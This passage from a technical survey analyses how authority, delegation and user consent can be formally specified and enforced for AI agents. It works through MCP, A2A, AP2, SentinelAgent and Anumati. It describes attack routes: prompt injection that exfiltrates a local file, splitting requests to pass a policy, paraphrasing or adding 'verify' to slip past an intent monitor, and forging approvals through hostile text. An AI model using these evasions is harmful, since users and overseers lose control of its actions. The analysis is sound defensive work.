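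Let `spent[g]` be the amount paid so far under grant g and every grant below it, and let `Line(g)` be g together with all the grants above it. A payment of x dollars then becomes:

```
Pay(p, g, x)   x > 0 ∧ g.receiver = p ∧ Usable(g, "pay")
               ∧ ∀ h ∈ Line(g) : spent[h] + x ≤ h.limit
               ∧ ∀ h ∈ Line(g) : spent'[h] = spent[h] + x
```

A payment has to fit under every limit on the way up, and it then counts against all of them.

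| Step | Assistant's total | Hotel agent's total | Train agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hotel agent pays $60 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Train agent tries to pay $60 | Refused: the total would be $120 | $60 | $0 |
| Train agent pays $40 | $100 | $60 | $40 |

The invariant is `∀ h : spent[h] ≤ h.limit`. It holds at the start, when every total is zero, and only `Pay` changes a total, so it holds for any number of agents. The condition `x > 0` stops an agent from reporting a negative payment, such as a refund that never happened, to free up money.

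The proof assumes that the check and the addition happen in one step. If two payment services both read a total of $0 before either updates it, each can approve $60. Either one service has to keep the total, or the services have to coordinate on every payment. The assistant's host can't keep the total if the agents make payments inside other companies' systems.

The assistant could avoid shared state by giving each agent $50. But if the hotel costs $60 and the train $20, the hotel agent can't pay, even though the trip costs only $80. Other rights that agents use up have the same problem. A token limited to 20 calls allows 40 if two agents hold copies with separate counters.

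### Rights from two people

Suppose Alice lets the second agent read her files, and Bob lets it send messages from his account. The agent reads Alice's draft contract and sends the text to one of Bob's clients. It correctly names Alice's grant for the read and Bob's for the message, and neither grant is wider than its parent. The client now has a document that Alice shared only with the agent.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. For example, a program without permission to read a password file still has authority to read it if another program reads the file and sends copies to the first. In the same way, Bob's client gained authority to read Alice's contract without receiving any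 permission. Monotone delegation does not prevent this because it limits only permissions.

We can calculate an outer limit on authority by drawing permissions as arrows and following them. Here one path leads from Alice's file to the agent and on to Bob's client. According to Miller and Shapiro, this method gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If there is no path, the information can't reach the client by any permitted route. If there is one, whether the information gets there depends on how the programs along the path behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language. For an agent controlled by a language model, it is safest to treat "maybe" as "yes" unless other software restricts the agent.

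One such restriction uses labels. If each item x in the agent's context has a list of the grants under which the agent read it, the host can require:

```
Send(p, x, g) ⇒ ∀ h ∈ x.sources : Root(h).giver = Root(g).giver
```

Text that the agent read with Alice's permission may then leave only with Alice's permission. The agent would need a separate conversation for each person's work, so that the labels don't mix. The rule also blocks some legitimate tasks. To arrange a meeting, the agent has to tell Bob when Alice is free, so Alice would need a way to permit that disclosure. The rule would not have stopped the Snyk attack, where one user had granted the rights both to read files and to fetch web pages.

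Tallam describes a related problem, in which an agent combines several permitted sources and the result reveals something that none of them reveals alone. In one attack Tallam cites, researchers split a legitimate request into harmless-looking subtasks that together broke a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, partly because nobody may know in advance which sources an agent will combine. A system can still restrict which sources an agent combines and record which ones contributed to each result.

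### The confused deputy

A deputy is a program that has rights of its own and acts at other people's request. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

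The user never had or delegated permission to write to the billing file, so there was no excessive grant to detect. The user gained authority over the file through the compiler. Checking file names would not have been a good solution, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might legitimately send output there. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two sources of authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

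The grant argument in `Call` works much like that system call. Suppose the assistant asks the second agent to summarise `archive/salaries.txt`, and the second agent has its own company's permission to read the archive. If the second agent names its company's grant, the server allows the call after checking that the agent may read the file, but not that it may do so for this user. The server would refuse the call if the agent named the user's grant instead, but the agent chooses which grant to name using a language model that hostile text can influence.

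Hardy's solution is to combine the object's name and the right to use it in one unforgeable reference, which he calls a capability:

```
By name        Ask(user, compiler, "SYSX/BILL")   the compiler's own rights decide
By reference   Ask(user, compiler, ref)           ref ∈ held[user], and the write uses ref
```

The user can't pass a reference to the billing file without having one. The compiler uses its separate reference to its statistics file only for statistics.

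Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between a name and a reference with two Unix commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two names, so `cp` needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and hands them to `cat`, which needs no other access. A file path in an MCP tool call is also a name. A token that permits reading only notes.txt is closer to a reference, if the second agent uses no other credential for the user's task.

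References don't prevent every attack of this kind. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, offer what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free of them. For every object the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions must hold:

```
no choice of the attacker's input changes the object's final value
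∨ the attacker could have written that final value directly
```

References stop an attacker from choosing an object that the attacker couldn't write to. They don't help if the deputy already has a reference to the object and the attacker controls what the deputy writes there. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a web server that an attacker uses to put hostile text into a database. An agent that updates customer records from incoming email has the same weakness, even if no email names a record.

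Rajani and colleagues prove that tracking what influenced every value, including through decisions, prevents all these attacks in their small language. This is essentially the labelling method used for content integrity. The method also needs endorsement, because a user may legitimately affect the billing file by submitting a longer program to compile.

### Predicting who can obtain a right

Permissions can be hard to predict too, once agents can create other agents and pass rights on under various conditions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in 1976 whether an algorithm could decide if a given right might ever leak to someone who should not have it. They described permissions as a table M, with a row for each principal and a column for each object, and the rules for changing it as commands. A simple command might be:

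```
command Pass(p, q, o)
    if   "read" ∈ M[p, o] and "employs" ∈ M[p, q]
    then add "read" to M[q, o]
```

Other commands can remove rights, or create and delete principals and objects. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every set of commands.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each principal represents one cell of the tape. Rights record the symbol in the cell, which cell comes next, and the machine's position and state. Each machine instruction becomes a command, and creating a principal lengthens the tape. A final command leaks the right only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

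This result means that some sets of rules are undecidable, and that such sets are easy to design. Miller and Shapiro point out that people often misread it as meaning that the question can never be decided. Researchers have proved at least three protection systems decidable.

Several restrictions make the question decidable. If no command can create principals or objects, the table has only finitely many possible contents, and a program can search them all, though this may take very long. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that the question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. Their proof bounds the length of the shortest leak, so a program needs to search only that far. In the take-grant model, where rights move between principals by a few fixed rules, a program can answer the question with a fast graph search.

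Delegation under the Parent rule can be just as simple. If any agent may pass on any right it has, a right can reach exactly the agents connected to its owner by a chain of possible grants. More complicated conditions, such as letting an agent delegate only while two others hold certain rights, can make an exact answer much harder to find when agents can also create new agents. Ignoring the conditions still gives a safe estimate, because adding them can't let a right reach an agent it couldn't reach without them.

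### What an action is for

Delegating a task also means leaving some decisions to the agent. In Patil's setting of government benefits, an agent with the right to query applicants' records can use it to check their eligibility or to profile them by demographic group. Both uses rely on the same right and may involve the same query, so narrowing the right further would not necessarily prevent profiling while still allowing eligibility checks.

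In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) define an action as being for a purpose if somebody chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. They developed this definition for privacy rules, such as the US rule limiting what hospital staff may use medical records for.

Their model is a Markov decision process, which describes a planner's situation as ⟨Q, A, t, r, γ⟩. Q is the set of states and A the set of actions, and t gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The reward r measures how well an action serves the purpose, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A plan σ chooses an action for every state, and its value from state q is:

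```
V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)      summed over every next state q′
```

A plan's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. Someone who cares only about a given purpose will choose a plan with the highest value. An action that appears in no such plan was not for that purpose.

In the main example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice he owns. He claims he did this for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects he did it for profit. Suppose the auditor can score the quality of the diagnosis under each option, and ignore the discount.

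| X-ray alone | His own practice | Another specialist | Could the referral be for treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Yes, because no option is better |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | No, because the other specialist is better |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | No, because the referral adds nothing |

The last row needs an extra rule, since a plan with a useless referral scores as high as one without it. Tschantz and colleagues therefore exclude redundant actions, which are those that could be removed from the plan without worsening its result. An action doesn't have to be necessary, however. In the first row, the physician could replace either referral with the other, but he needs one of them to get the better diagnosis. A referral can still be for treatment even if the test fails, provided it had some chance of success and was part of the best available plan.

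The first row also shows that an audit can sometimes rule out a purpose but can never confirm one, because the physician could have made the same referral for treatment or for profit. Similarly, if two runs of an agent consist of identical actions and differ only in purpose, no formula about those actions can accept one run and reject the other.

To use this definition on agents, someone would have to model the task and score how well each action serves it. The definition also assumes a rational planner, but language models often take unnecessary steps. An agent that read an irrelevant record by mistake would fail the test, although that may be the right result for privacy. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge difficulties when a planner has several purposes at once.

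Two later papers extended the idea. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) models what the planner knows, so that the definition covers the use of information as well as visible actions. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adds a check on whether the stated purpose can still be achieved. With that check, an agent could not justify reading a record by naming a decision that the remaining steps can't produce, but it could still give a false purpose that was achievable.

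Another approach is to leave the agent fewer decisions. Tallam describes PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, which uses the task description to predict which tool calls each service should receive, and tracks where the values in those calls come from. In its tests, PAuth completed every harmless task and raised a warning for every injected attack. It is only as effective as its predictions, and an agent can still misuse a call that PAuth predicted.

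### SentinelAgent's intent check

Patil's SentinelAgent tries to judge purpose from the words an agent uses when it delegates a subtask. Its intent check has three layers:

1. A filter rejects descriptions that contain suspicious terms, such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".
2. A language model trained to compare sentences reports whether the subtask contradicts the user's original goal.
3. If the model reports a contradiction, a final rule overrides it when the description contains ordinary words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious terms.

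The override reduces false alarms, but an attacker who includes "verify" and avoids the listed terms will pass regardless of the model's output.

With an off-the-shelf model, the check detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After Patil tuned the model on 190 examples of government delegations, detection rose to 88.3% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Detection fell to 13% (three of 23) when the attacks were carefully paraphrased.

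Patil also wrote eight descriptions that each fit both a harmless and a harmful purpose. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", for instance, could mean supporting veterans or selling their data to insurers. The off-the-shelf model found no contradiction in any of them, and the tuned model found none in six of the eight.

Patil concludes from this that no deterministic algorithm can classify intent without errors unless the descriptions follow a formal grammar. Patil appeals to Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. But descriptions in ordinary language are not programs, and Patil presents the link as an analogy, not a formal proof.

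The eight descriptions support a simpler argument that any classifier reading only the text must treat both purposes alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. A probabilistic classifier has the same problem because it assigns the same probabilities in both cases. A formal grammar wouldn't help either if the same sentence could still describe both purposes. The missing information has to come from outside the text. Ambiguity also causes errors in deployed products. Tallam cites an evaluation in which the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a false negative rate of 81% in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

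Patil tested SentinelAgent on DelegationBench v4, a benchmark of 150 attacks and 366 harmless delegations. Besides the intent check, SentinelAgent limits which operations an agent can call and which types of output it can return.

| Checks in use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Intent, with the off-the-shelf model | 20 of 150 |
| Operations | 130 of 150 |
| Output types | 20 of 150 |
| Operations and output types | 150 of 150 |
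| All three | 150 of 150 |

None of these combinations blocked a harmless delegation. The two deterministic checks already catch every attack, so the intent check detects no additional ones. Patil says it stops some attacks earlier, before the agent receives a token. Patil reports that the tuned check scored 88.3% on this benchmark, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage. The 88.3% is probably the cross-validation figure.

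Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the three checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges this weakness. Patil also acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted operation, returned a permitted type of output and had an innocent task description. For example, an agent could reject an applicant for discriminatory reasons and return an ordinary eligibility decision. The benchmark contains no attack that passes both deterministic checks, so the system's perfect score provides no evidence about this kind of misuse.

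## Explicit consent as a condition on actions

"Consent" can refer to a user approving an agent's action, such as paying a hotel, or to an agent deciding to accept terms whose consequences fall on the user, such as a booking service's terms of use. Neither replaces the other. Accepting the terms doesn't permit the agent to make a payment, and approving a payment doesn't show that anyone agreed to how the service stores a guest's data.

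The property of explicit consent concerns the user's approval of the agent's actions. An agent's acceptance of a service's terms needs its own rules.

### Six ways to satisfy a weak rule

The simplest version of the requirement is that every sensitive call has an earlier approval. With `hist`, the model's complete record of past events, this becomes:

```
∀ j : Sensitive(hist[j]) ⇒ ∃ i < j : IsApproval(hist[i])
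```

Suppose the assistant is arranging a trip and can call a payment tool. Every trace in this table satisfies the formula.

| Approval | What happens next | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves $60 to the hotel | The assistant pays $600 | Changed arguments |
| The user approves $60 to the hotel | The assistant pays $60 twice | Reuse |
| The user approves $60 to the hotel | The assistant pays two months later, after the trip | Expiry |
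| The user approves $60, then cancels | The assistant pays anyway | Withdrawal |
| Bob approves $60 from Alice's account | The assistant pays | Wrong person |
| The user approves "arrange my trip" | The assistant pays $60 | Parent task only |

Each approval needs to specify the set of arguments it permits, so that an action can't run with different ones. The set may contain a single payment or a class of payments, such as any amount up to $60 to this hotel. The action's final values have to be checked against this set. If the user approves a payment to a hotel by name and the tool then looks up the account number, whoever controls the lookup decides where the money goes. MCP's confirmation procedure has a similar weakness, because the client repeats the original call with the user's answer, and the repeated call could have different arguments from the one the user saw.

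Many MCP hosts offer an "Always Allow" button, which approves a tool with any arguments. A user who clicks it to let an agent read one public bug report on GitHub may also be approving access to every private repository the tool can reach.

An agent can reuse an approval because two calls can both refer to it. Each call has to name the approval it relies on, so that the host can count how often the agent has used it. Lost replies complicate the count, because if the service takes a payment but its reply never arrives, the agent can't tell whether to try again. Counting every attempt would block a legitimate retry, while ignoring retries would let the agent pay twice. The usual remedy is to give each intended payment its own identifier, so that the service can recognise a repeat and charge only once.

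Whether consent expires on time depends on the clock used. ExMCP, an MCP library for the Elixir programming language, stores expiry times as readings of a clock that only counts forward from an arbitrary starting point. Its documentation describes a classic bug in which a developer sets the expiry time in seconds since 1970 instead, which would grant consent for decades. The library refuses consent if an expiry time is unreadable, already past or implausibly far ahead.

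An approval stays in the history after the user withdraws it, so the rule must also check for a withdrawal between the approval and the call. These events may reach different machines in different orders. For example, a user can click "cancel" before the payment goes out, but the cancellation can reach the payment service afterwards. The model therefore has to specify which machine's order counts, and the payment service's is the natural choice.

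Consent may come from the wrong source, either another user, as with Bob, or a piece of software. When an A2A agent pauses a task to ask for authorisation, the request travels back along the chain of agents, and an agent in the middle might answer it without asking anyone. Some actions need consent from two people. Before an agent sends Alice's draft contract from Bob's account, Alice should approve the disclosure and Bob should approve the use of his account.

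Zheng and colleagues identified missing or overly coarse consent as one cause of the Snyk attack, in which a request to summarise a page led to a local file being read and transmitted. Approval of a whole task can still be explicit if it defines which actions are allowed, such as paying hotels and railways up to $60 each. Otherwise, whether "arrange my trip" includes a payment is a matter of interpretation, and if the language model does the interpreting, the agent is deciding the limits of its own permission.

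### The full condition

The same call can be acceptable in one task and not in another. A user may let the assistant read notes.txt for a private summary, but not for an email to a client. The approval therefore has to identify the task. MCP no longer has a session identifier that could do this, as Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains, so a host that offers "allow for this session" has to define and track the session itself.

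The approval should also refer to the tool's description as it stood when the user approved it. Otherwise, a server could change what the tool does and keep the old approval.

Let `Required(c)` be the set of people who must approve call c, which is empty for calls that aren't sensitive and for events that aren't calls. The full condition is then:

```
Consent ≜ ∀ j : ∀ u ∈ Required(hist[j]) : ∃ i < j : Covers(u, i, j)

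Covers(u, i, j) ≜ LET a = hist[i], c = hist[j] IN
    IsApproval(a) ∧ a.by = u                           approver
  ∧ a.agent = c.agent ∧ a.tool = c.tool                action
  ∧ c.args ∈ a.args                                    arguments
  ∧ a.task = c.task ∧ a.manifest = c.manifest          context
  ∧ c.time < a.expiry                                  expiry
  ∧ ∀ k : i < k < j ⇒ hist[k] ≠ Withdraw(u, a.id)      withdrawal
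  ∧ a.id ∈ c.approvals ∧ Uses(a.id, j) ≤ a.max         number of uses
```

Each approval has its own identifier, and `Uses(id, j)` counts the calls up to and including position j that contain that identifier. An approval for a single payment has a maximum of 1 use, so a second call with its identifier makes the condition false. Every required person must give an approval that covers the call, so Bob's approval of the contract email doesn't replace Alice's.

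The condition is a safety property, since any violation is visible as soon as the unapproved call happens. To enforce it without storing the whole history, a host can keep a list of current approvals with the number of uses left, delete those that have expired or been withdrawn, and check the condition's remaining clauses before each call. The host must check and reduce the count in one indivisible step, as with shared spending limits.

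The formula assumes that an `Approve` event comes from the person it names. If the host treated a sentence in the conversation as an approval, a hostile web page could forge an approval by including such a sentence. The host therefore needs an input that the model can't produce, such as a button in the host's interface or a signature made with a key that the agent can't use. Even then, the formula doesn't establish whether the approver understood what they were approving.

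### Who decides which actions are sensitive

If `Required(c)` is empty for every call, the condition holds however the agent behaves. The choice of sensitive actions therefore matters as much as the rule. Zheng and Zhang give tool invocation, delegation and data access as examples. Taken literally, that list covers nearly everything an agent does, including fetching a page the user asked it to summarise.

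The server is a poor choice to make this decision because an attacker who runs one can describe a dangerous tool as harmless. The language model is no better, since hostile text can influence its judgement. The decision belongs to people with something at stake, namely the user and the owner of any data or account that the action affects. An employer may have a claim too. The host can combine their requirements:

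```
Required(c) ≜ UserRule(c) ∪ OwnerRule(c) ∪ EmployerRule(c)
```

Each rule lists the people who must approve an action. Anyone can add an approver, but nobody can remove one that somebody else requires. MCP makes the host responsible for consent, so in practice the company that writes the host often decides through its default settings.

A fixed list of dangerous tools isn't enough, and a better rule would depend on the labels on the context as well as the tool. In the Snyk attack, the fetching tool was harmless until the text of a private file entered the context, and then it could send the file out. The rule would require the file owner's approval for any fetch that could carry the file's text. The user wouldn't need to approve fetches made before the assistant had read anything private.

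### What the protocols require

Technical specifications usually write their requirement words in capitals. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reasons, after considering the consequences, and "MAY" leaves the choice to them. The studies by Zheng and Zhang and by Zheng and colleagues found these levels for user consent in the protocol texts of early 2026:

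| Protocol | Requirement on consent | An agent or host that never asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | "SHOULD obtain consent" | Goes against a recommendation |
| A2A | Not specified | Breaks no rule |
| Agent Client Protocol | "MAY" | Breaks no rule |

The wording for MCP is Zheng and colleagues' own summary. MCP's November 2025 specification also listed principles, including that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, and by the usual convention such words have their special meaning only when capitalised. A developer could easily read the sentence as binding, while a conformance tester could read it as advice.

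Optional permission is especially risky in the Agent Client Protocol because agents can write files, and Zheng and Zhang found no restriction on the paths. An attacker who controls the agent through hostile text could therefore change a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, to run their own code on the developer's machine.

Version 1.0 of A2A includes a pause for authorisation but leaves open the full condition's clauses on arguments, expiry and withdrawal. Two companies could therefore both support the pause and still disagree about those clauses.

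*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists the MCP maintainers' five priority areas for future releases, and consent is not one of them. The closest is agent identity and security for businesses, which could help a server establish who gave an approval.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A merchant or bank that receives a payment request from an agent does not see the user approve it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, therefore records the approval in a signed document called a mandate. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) notes that AP2 uses A2A's extension mechanism to advertise that an agent can handle payments.

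In the original design, how the user approves a purchase depends on whether they are present. If they are, the merchant first fixes the contents and price of the shopping cart. The user then reviews and signs the cart, producing a cart mandate. The agent can't change the price or add an item without invalidating the signature, and it can't sign a new cart without the user's key. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

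A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance. The mandate sets conditions for a purchase, such as two concert tickets for at most $200 in total once sales open. If sales open at midnight, the agent can buy the tickets while the user is asleep.

Both mandates fit the full condition, but they differ in the arguments clause. In a cart mandate, `a.args` contains one exact purchase, while in an intent mandate it contains every purchase that meets the conditions, including offers that didn't exist when the user signed. Under an intent mandate, a hostile website could still steer the agent towards the worst tickets under $200, or towards a dishonest seller if the conditions don't restrict the seller. An intent mandate can also describe the purchase in ordinary language, such as "good seats", which requires somebody's judgement to check, whereas a program can check "at most $200"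 with a simple comparison.

A signature identifies the signing key and makes changes to the text detectable, so it supports the approver and arguments clauses. It can't show how often an agent has already used the mandate or whether the user has withdrawn it, because those facts change after the user signs. Suppose the agent presents the same intent mandate to two ticket sellers. Each purchase meets the conditions and each seller can verify the signature, yet the user ends up with four tickets instead of two. To prevent this, the sellers or the payment provider must check a shared record of uses and withdrawals before accepting the mandate. This check matters most when the user is absent and can't notice the duplicate.

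### Anumati: accepting a service's terms

Suppose the assistant is to use another company's data analysis service. The company forbids customers to combine data from different sessions to build profiles of people. An access token can show that the assistant may call the service, but it doesn't contain this restriction. Kadaboina points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, contracts formed by software agents bind the people the agents act for, even if those people are unaware of them.

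Kadaboina's proposal is called Anumati, Sanskrit for consent. It distinguishes proof of acceptance, which shows that a party agreed to a document at a certain time, from proof of adherence, which shows that the party considered the relevant clause before each action. It uses three kinds of record:

- A policy document contains the service's terms as a list of claims. Each claim permits, prohibits or requires something, and has an identifier that stays the same in later versions unless its meaning changes. The document also has a version number and a hash of its contents.
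- A consent record contains the agent's response to every claim in one version, including whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The overall decision is "accepted", "rejected" or "conditional".
- An adherence event records the agent's decision about one attempted action under one claim. The decision is "permit", "deny" or "escalate", and the agent adds its reasoning in ordinary language.

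Each consent record points to the previous one, forming a chain, and the adherence events form a second chain. A conditional decision lets the agent keep using part of the service. If the agent disputes the claim on profiling, the service must block every skill that claim governs, while other skills remain available.

For a demonstration, Kadaboina built a marketing agent and a data analysis agent, both running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The marketing agent accepted three prohibitions. It then tried to call the service to profile customers' behaviour, and its own software blocked the call before it reached the service. A second call, for statistical analysis, went through. The demonstration shows that the messages work over ordinary A2A software, but not that the service could detect a false statement of purpose, because the calling agent both stated the purpose and decided whether to allow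 the call.

In Anumati's stricter mode, the agent sends each adherence event to the service and must wait for a "permit" before it proceeds. In local mode, the agent decides alone and the service only stores the event. The service declares on its agent card which mode applies.

Kadaboina also wrote a TLA+ model of the agreement between one agent and one service. The agreement starts in the state "Idle" and moves to "PolicyFetched" when the agent retrieves the terms. From there it moves to "Accepted", "Rejected" or "Conditional". A new version of the policy or a change in the agent makes it "Stale", after which the agent has to consent again. The seventh state, "GovernanceReview", occurs only with an optional extension. TLC checked seven safety properties (S1 to S7) and two liveness properties (L1 and L2):

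| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| S1 | The agent calls a skill only if at least one consent record in the chain is "accepted" or "conditional" |
| S2 | Both chains only ever grow |
| S3 | Every adherence event refers to an existing consent record |
| S4 | At least one "permit" under an undisputed claim comes before every skill call |
| S5 | A disputed claim always produces "deny" or "escalate" |
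| S6 | No adherence event for a disputed claim has the decision "permit" |
| S7 | The agent calls no skill if its configuration has changed since the consent record |
| L1 | A new policy version or a changed configuration eventually leads to a new consent record |
| L2 | A changed configuration eventually leads to new consent |

As worded, some of these properties overlap. An adherence event has only three possible decisions, so S5 and S6 rule out the same thing, and L2 is part of L1. The liveness properties assume weak fairness for the agent's steps towards new consent.

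TLC found no violations with up to three new policy versions, two changes to the agent and four adherence events for each period of consent. Kadaboina acknowledges that this is not a proof for larger values.

An agent's software may change after the agent accepts terms but before it acts on them, a problem that rarely arises with human consent. S7 addresses this by including a hash of the agent's model name, tools and settings in each consent record. The service can't verify this hash, because the agent calculates and reports it. The hash also stays the same if a company updates a model without changing its name.

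### An old acceptance under a new policy

*Anumati*'s first property has the same weakness as the first formula for user approval. It requires an acceptance somewhere in the chain but doesn't specify which version of the policy the agent accepted. If version 1 of the analysis service's policy allowed profiling and version 2 forbids it, accepting either version would satisfy the property.

| Event | Consent chain | Does S1 allow a call? |
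|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts version 1 | Version 1 accepted | Yes |
| The service publishes version 2 | Version 1 accepted | Yes |
| The agent rejects version 2 | Version 1 accepted, version 2 rejected | Yes |

The last row is the most serious because S1 holds even though the agent has refused the current terms. The other properties in the list don't exclude this trace either. A "permit" from before the change satisfies S4, which also doesn't require a separate permit for each call. S7 covers changes to the agent but not to the policy. L1 only requires a new consent record eventually, which can be a rejection, and it doesn't restrict calls made before then.

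Kadaboina's written rules are stricter than the properties. When an agent first consents, the service must check that the record matches the current policy's hash. The service can also set the consent record to end automatically "on_version_bump", which blocks every skill as soon as a new policy version appears. If it chooses "on_capability_change" instead, only a change in the agent ends the consent, so an acceptance of version 1 survives the publication of version 2. Choosing "on_version_bump" conflicts with S7, which forbids any call after a change in the agent, because a record that ends only with a new policy version should survive such a change.

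*Anumati / ACAP*, the project's website, lists "version-gated re-acceptance" among the things its TLA+ specification covers. Whether the model excludes the trace above depends on the conditions attached to its action for calling a skill. If that action is possible only in the states "Accepted" and "Conditional", and every new version immediately makes the agreement "Stale", the model has no such trace. The protection would then come from the action's conditions. A developer who later removed them could rerun TLC on S1 and still see it pass, so the requirement deserves a property of its own:

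```
Invoke(skill) ⇒ Last(chain).decision ∈ {"accepted", "conditional"}
                ∧ Last(chain).policy_hash = policy.hash
```

Both parts refer to the latest record, so neither an old acceptance nor a rejected new version would be enough. The rules for disputed claims would still apply.

Keeping a separate chain of records for each policy version could also close the gap. In the paper, the chain continues from one version to the next, but Kadaboina's *Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol*, a machine-readable description of version 1.0.0, specifies a chain "per agent-pair per policy version". If the service applies S1 only to the current version's chain, that chain is empty when a new policy appears, and S1 blocks every call until the agent accepts. This works only if the service selects the chain itself, because an agent that checks for new versions occasionally may still treat the old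 one as current.

*Consent Verification Monitoring* (2023) estimates that a company whose data practices are changing rapidly issues a few new versions of its privacy policy a year, so a long task could start under one version and finish under another. Blocking the task as soon as the policy changes could leave it half done, while letting it finish means acting under terms that no longer apply. Kadaboina suggests a grace period in which running tasks may finish but new ones may not start, and does not specify the details. To model this, each task would need to record the policy's hash when it begins, and the new property would compare the consent record with that hash until the grace period ends.

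The July 2026 release of MCP removed the opening handshake, so Kadaboina's MCP version also needs to change. It announces the service's policy in the reply to that handshake and has to move the announcement to another message.

None of the nine properties requires the user to approve the terms. Accepting a contract for someone is arguably itself a sensitive action, so the full condition for user consent should apply to it: the user should have approved either this policy or a class that includes it, such as free services that don't share data. *ACAP Extensions* partly addresses this. It raises the concern that users who see a prompt for every new version will learn to click through, so it has a supervising agent sort each change into one of three tiers: approve automatically, review by the supervising agent, or ask a person. Two further properties in the TLA+ model cover the supervisor's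 review and the tier that requires a person. In the other two tiers, the agent can commit the user to new terms without asking, and the user has consented only if they approved the sorting rules beforehand.

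## What a record of consent cannot establish

A single click approving an agent's rules for accepting new terms can satisfy every clause of the full consent condition, even if the user never read the rules. Doctors and courts have long faced the same problem with signed forms, which don't show whether the patient knew what the signature allowed. Their debates have produced the most developed account of what valid consent requires.

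### Conditions of valid consent

Most accounts of informed consent list five elements:

- Capacity: the person is able to understand the choice and make it.
- Disclosure: somebody tells the person what matters for the decision.
- Understanding: the person grasps that information.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the decision, for example through threats.
- Authorisation: the person gives permission and doesn't merely go along.

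Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that this list is not a definition of informed consent. A physician who undergoes a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure. Going along with something also differs from authorising it. For example, a child who submits to a school principal's spanking has not authorised it. A person who authorises an action gives someone else the right to carry it out and accepts some responsibility for the result.

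Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. A person gives autonomous authorisation by intentionally permitting something that they substantially understand, while substantially free from others' control. Effective consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a minimum age or a witness. In their example, a 19-year-old agrees after careful thought to give her twin sister a kidney, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective. A patient who signs a form without reading it may give effective consent without knowing what it permits.

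The full consent condition is a rule for effective consent. A user who types "yes, pay the hotel" into the conversation may well be authorising the payment autonomously, but the host can't accept a typed sentence as an approval. In *Informed Consent* (1995), Beauchamp and Faden treat autonomous choice as the benchmark for institutional rules, but accept that institutions must also consider fairness and cost.

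### What a protocol can observe

| Condition | What a host can record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An age check | Whether this person can weigh the choice today |
| Disclosure | The text on the screen and when it appeared | Whether the text covered what matters to this person |
| Understanding | Time taken, or answers to a question | What the person believed they were approving |
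| Voluntariness | Whether the screen offered a way to refuse | Pressure from an employer or relative |
| Authorisation | A press of "Allow", or a signature | Whether the person meant it as permission |

The host can directly observe that a text appeared and that someone pressed a button, but it can only collect evidence of whether that person understood the text. The protocol's state contains little about whether the person had the capacity to consent or was under outside pressure.

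Suppose two users see "Pay $60 to the hotel" and press "Allow" after eight seconds. One knows that this is the full price, while the other believes it is a refundable deposit. Let `Record(w)` be everything the protocol stores in situation w, and let `Valid(w)` be true if the consent in that situation is valid:

```
Record(w₁) = Record(w₂) ∧ Valid(w₁) ∧ ¬Valid(w₂)
```

No formula over the stored facts can give the right result for both users, just as none can when a task description fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose. The host could store more facts, for example by asking each user whether the hotel will refund the money. The answers would distinguish these two users, but not two others who differ on the cancellation date, and every extra question takes time.

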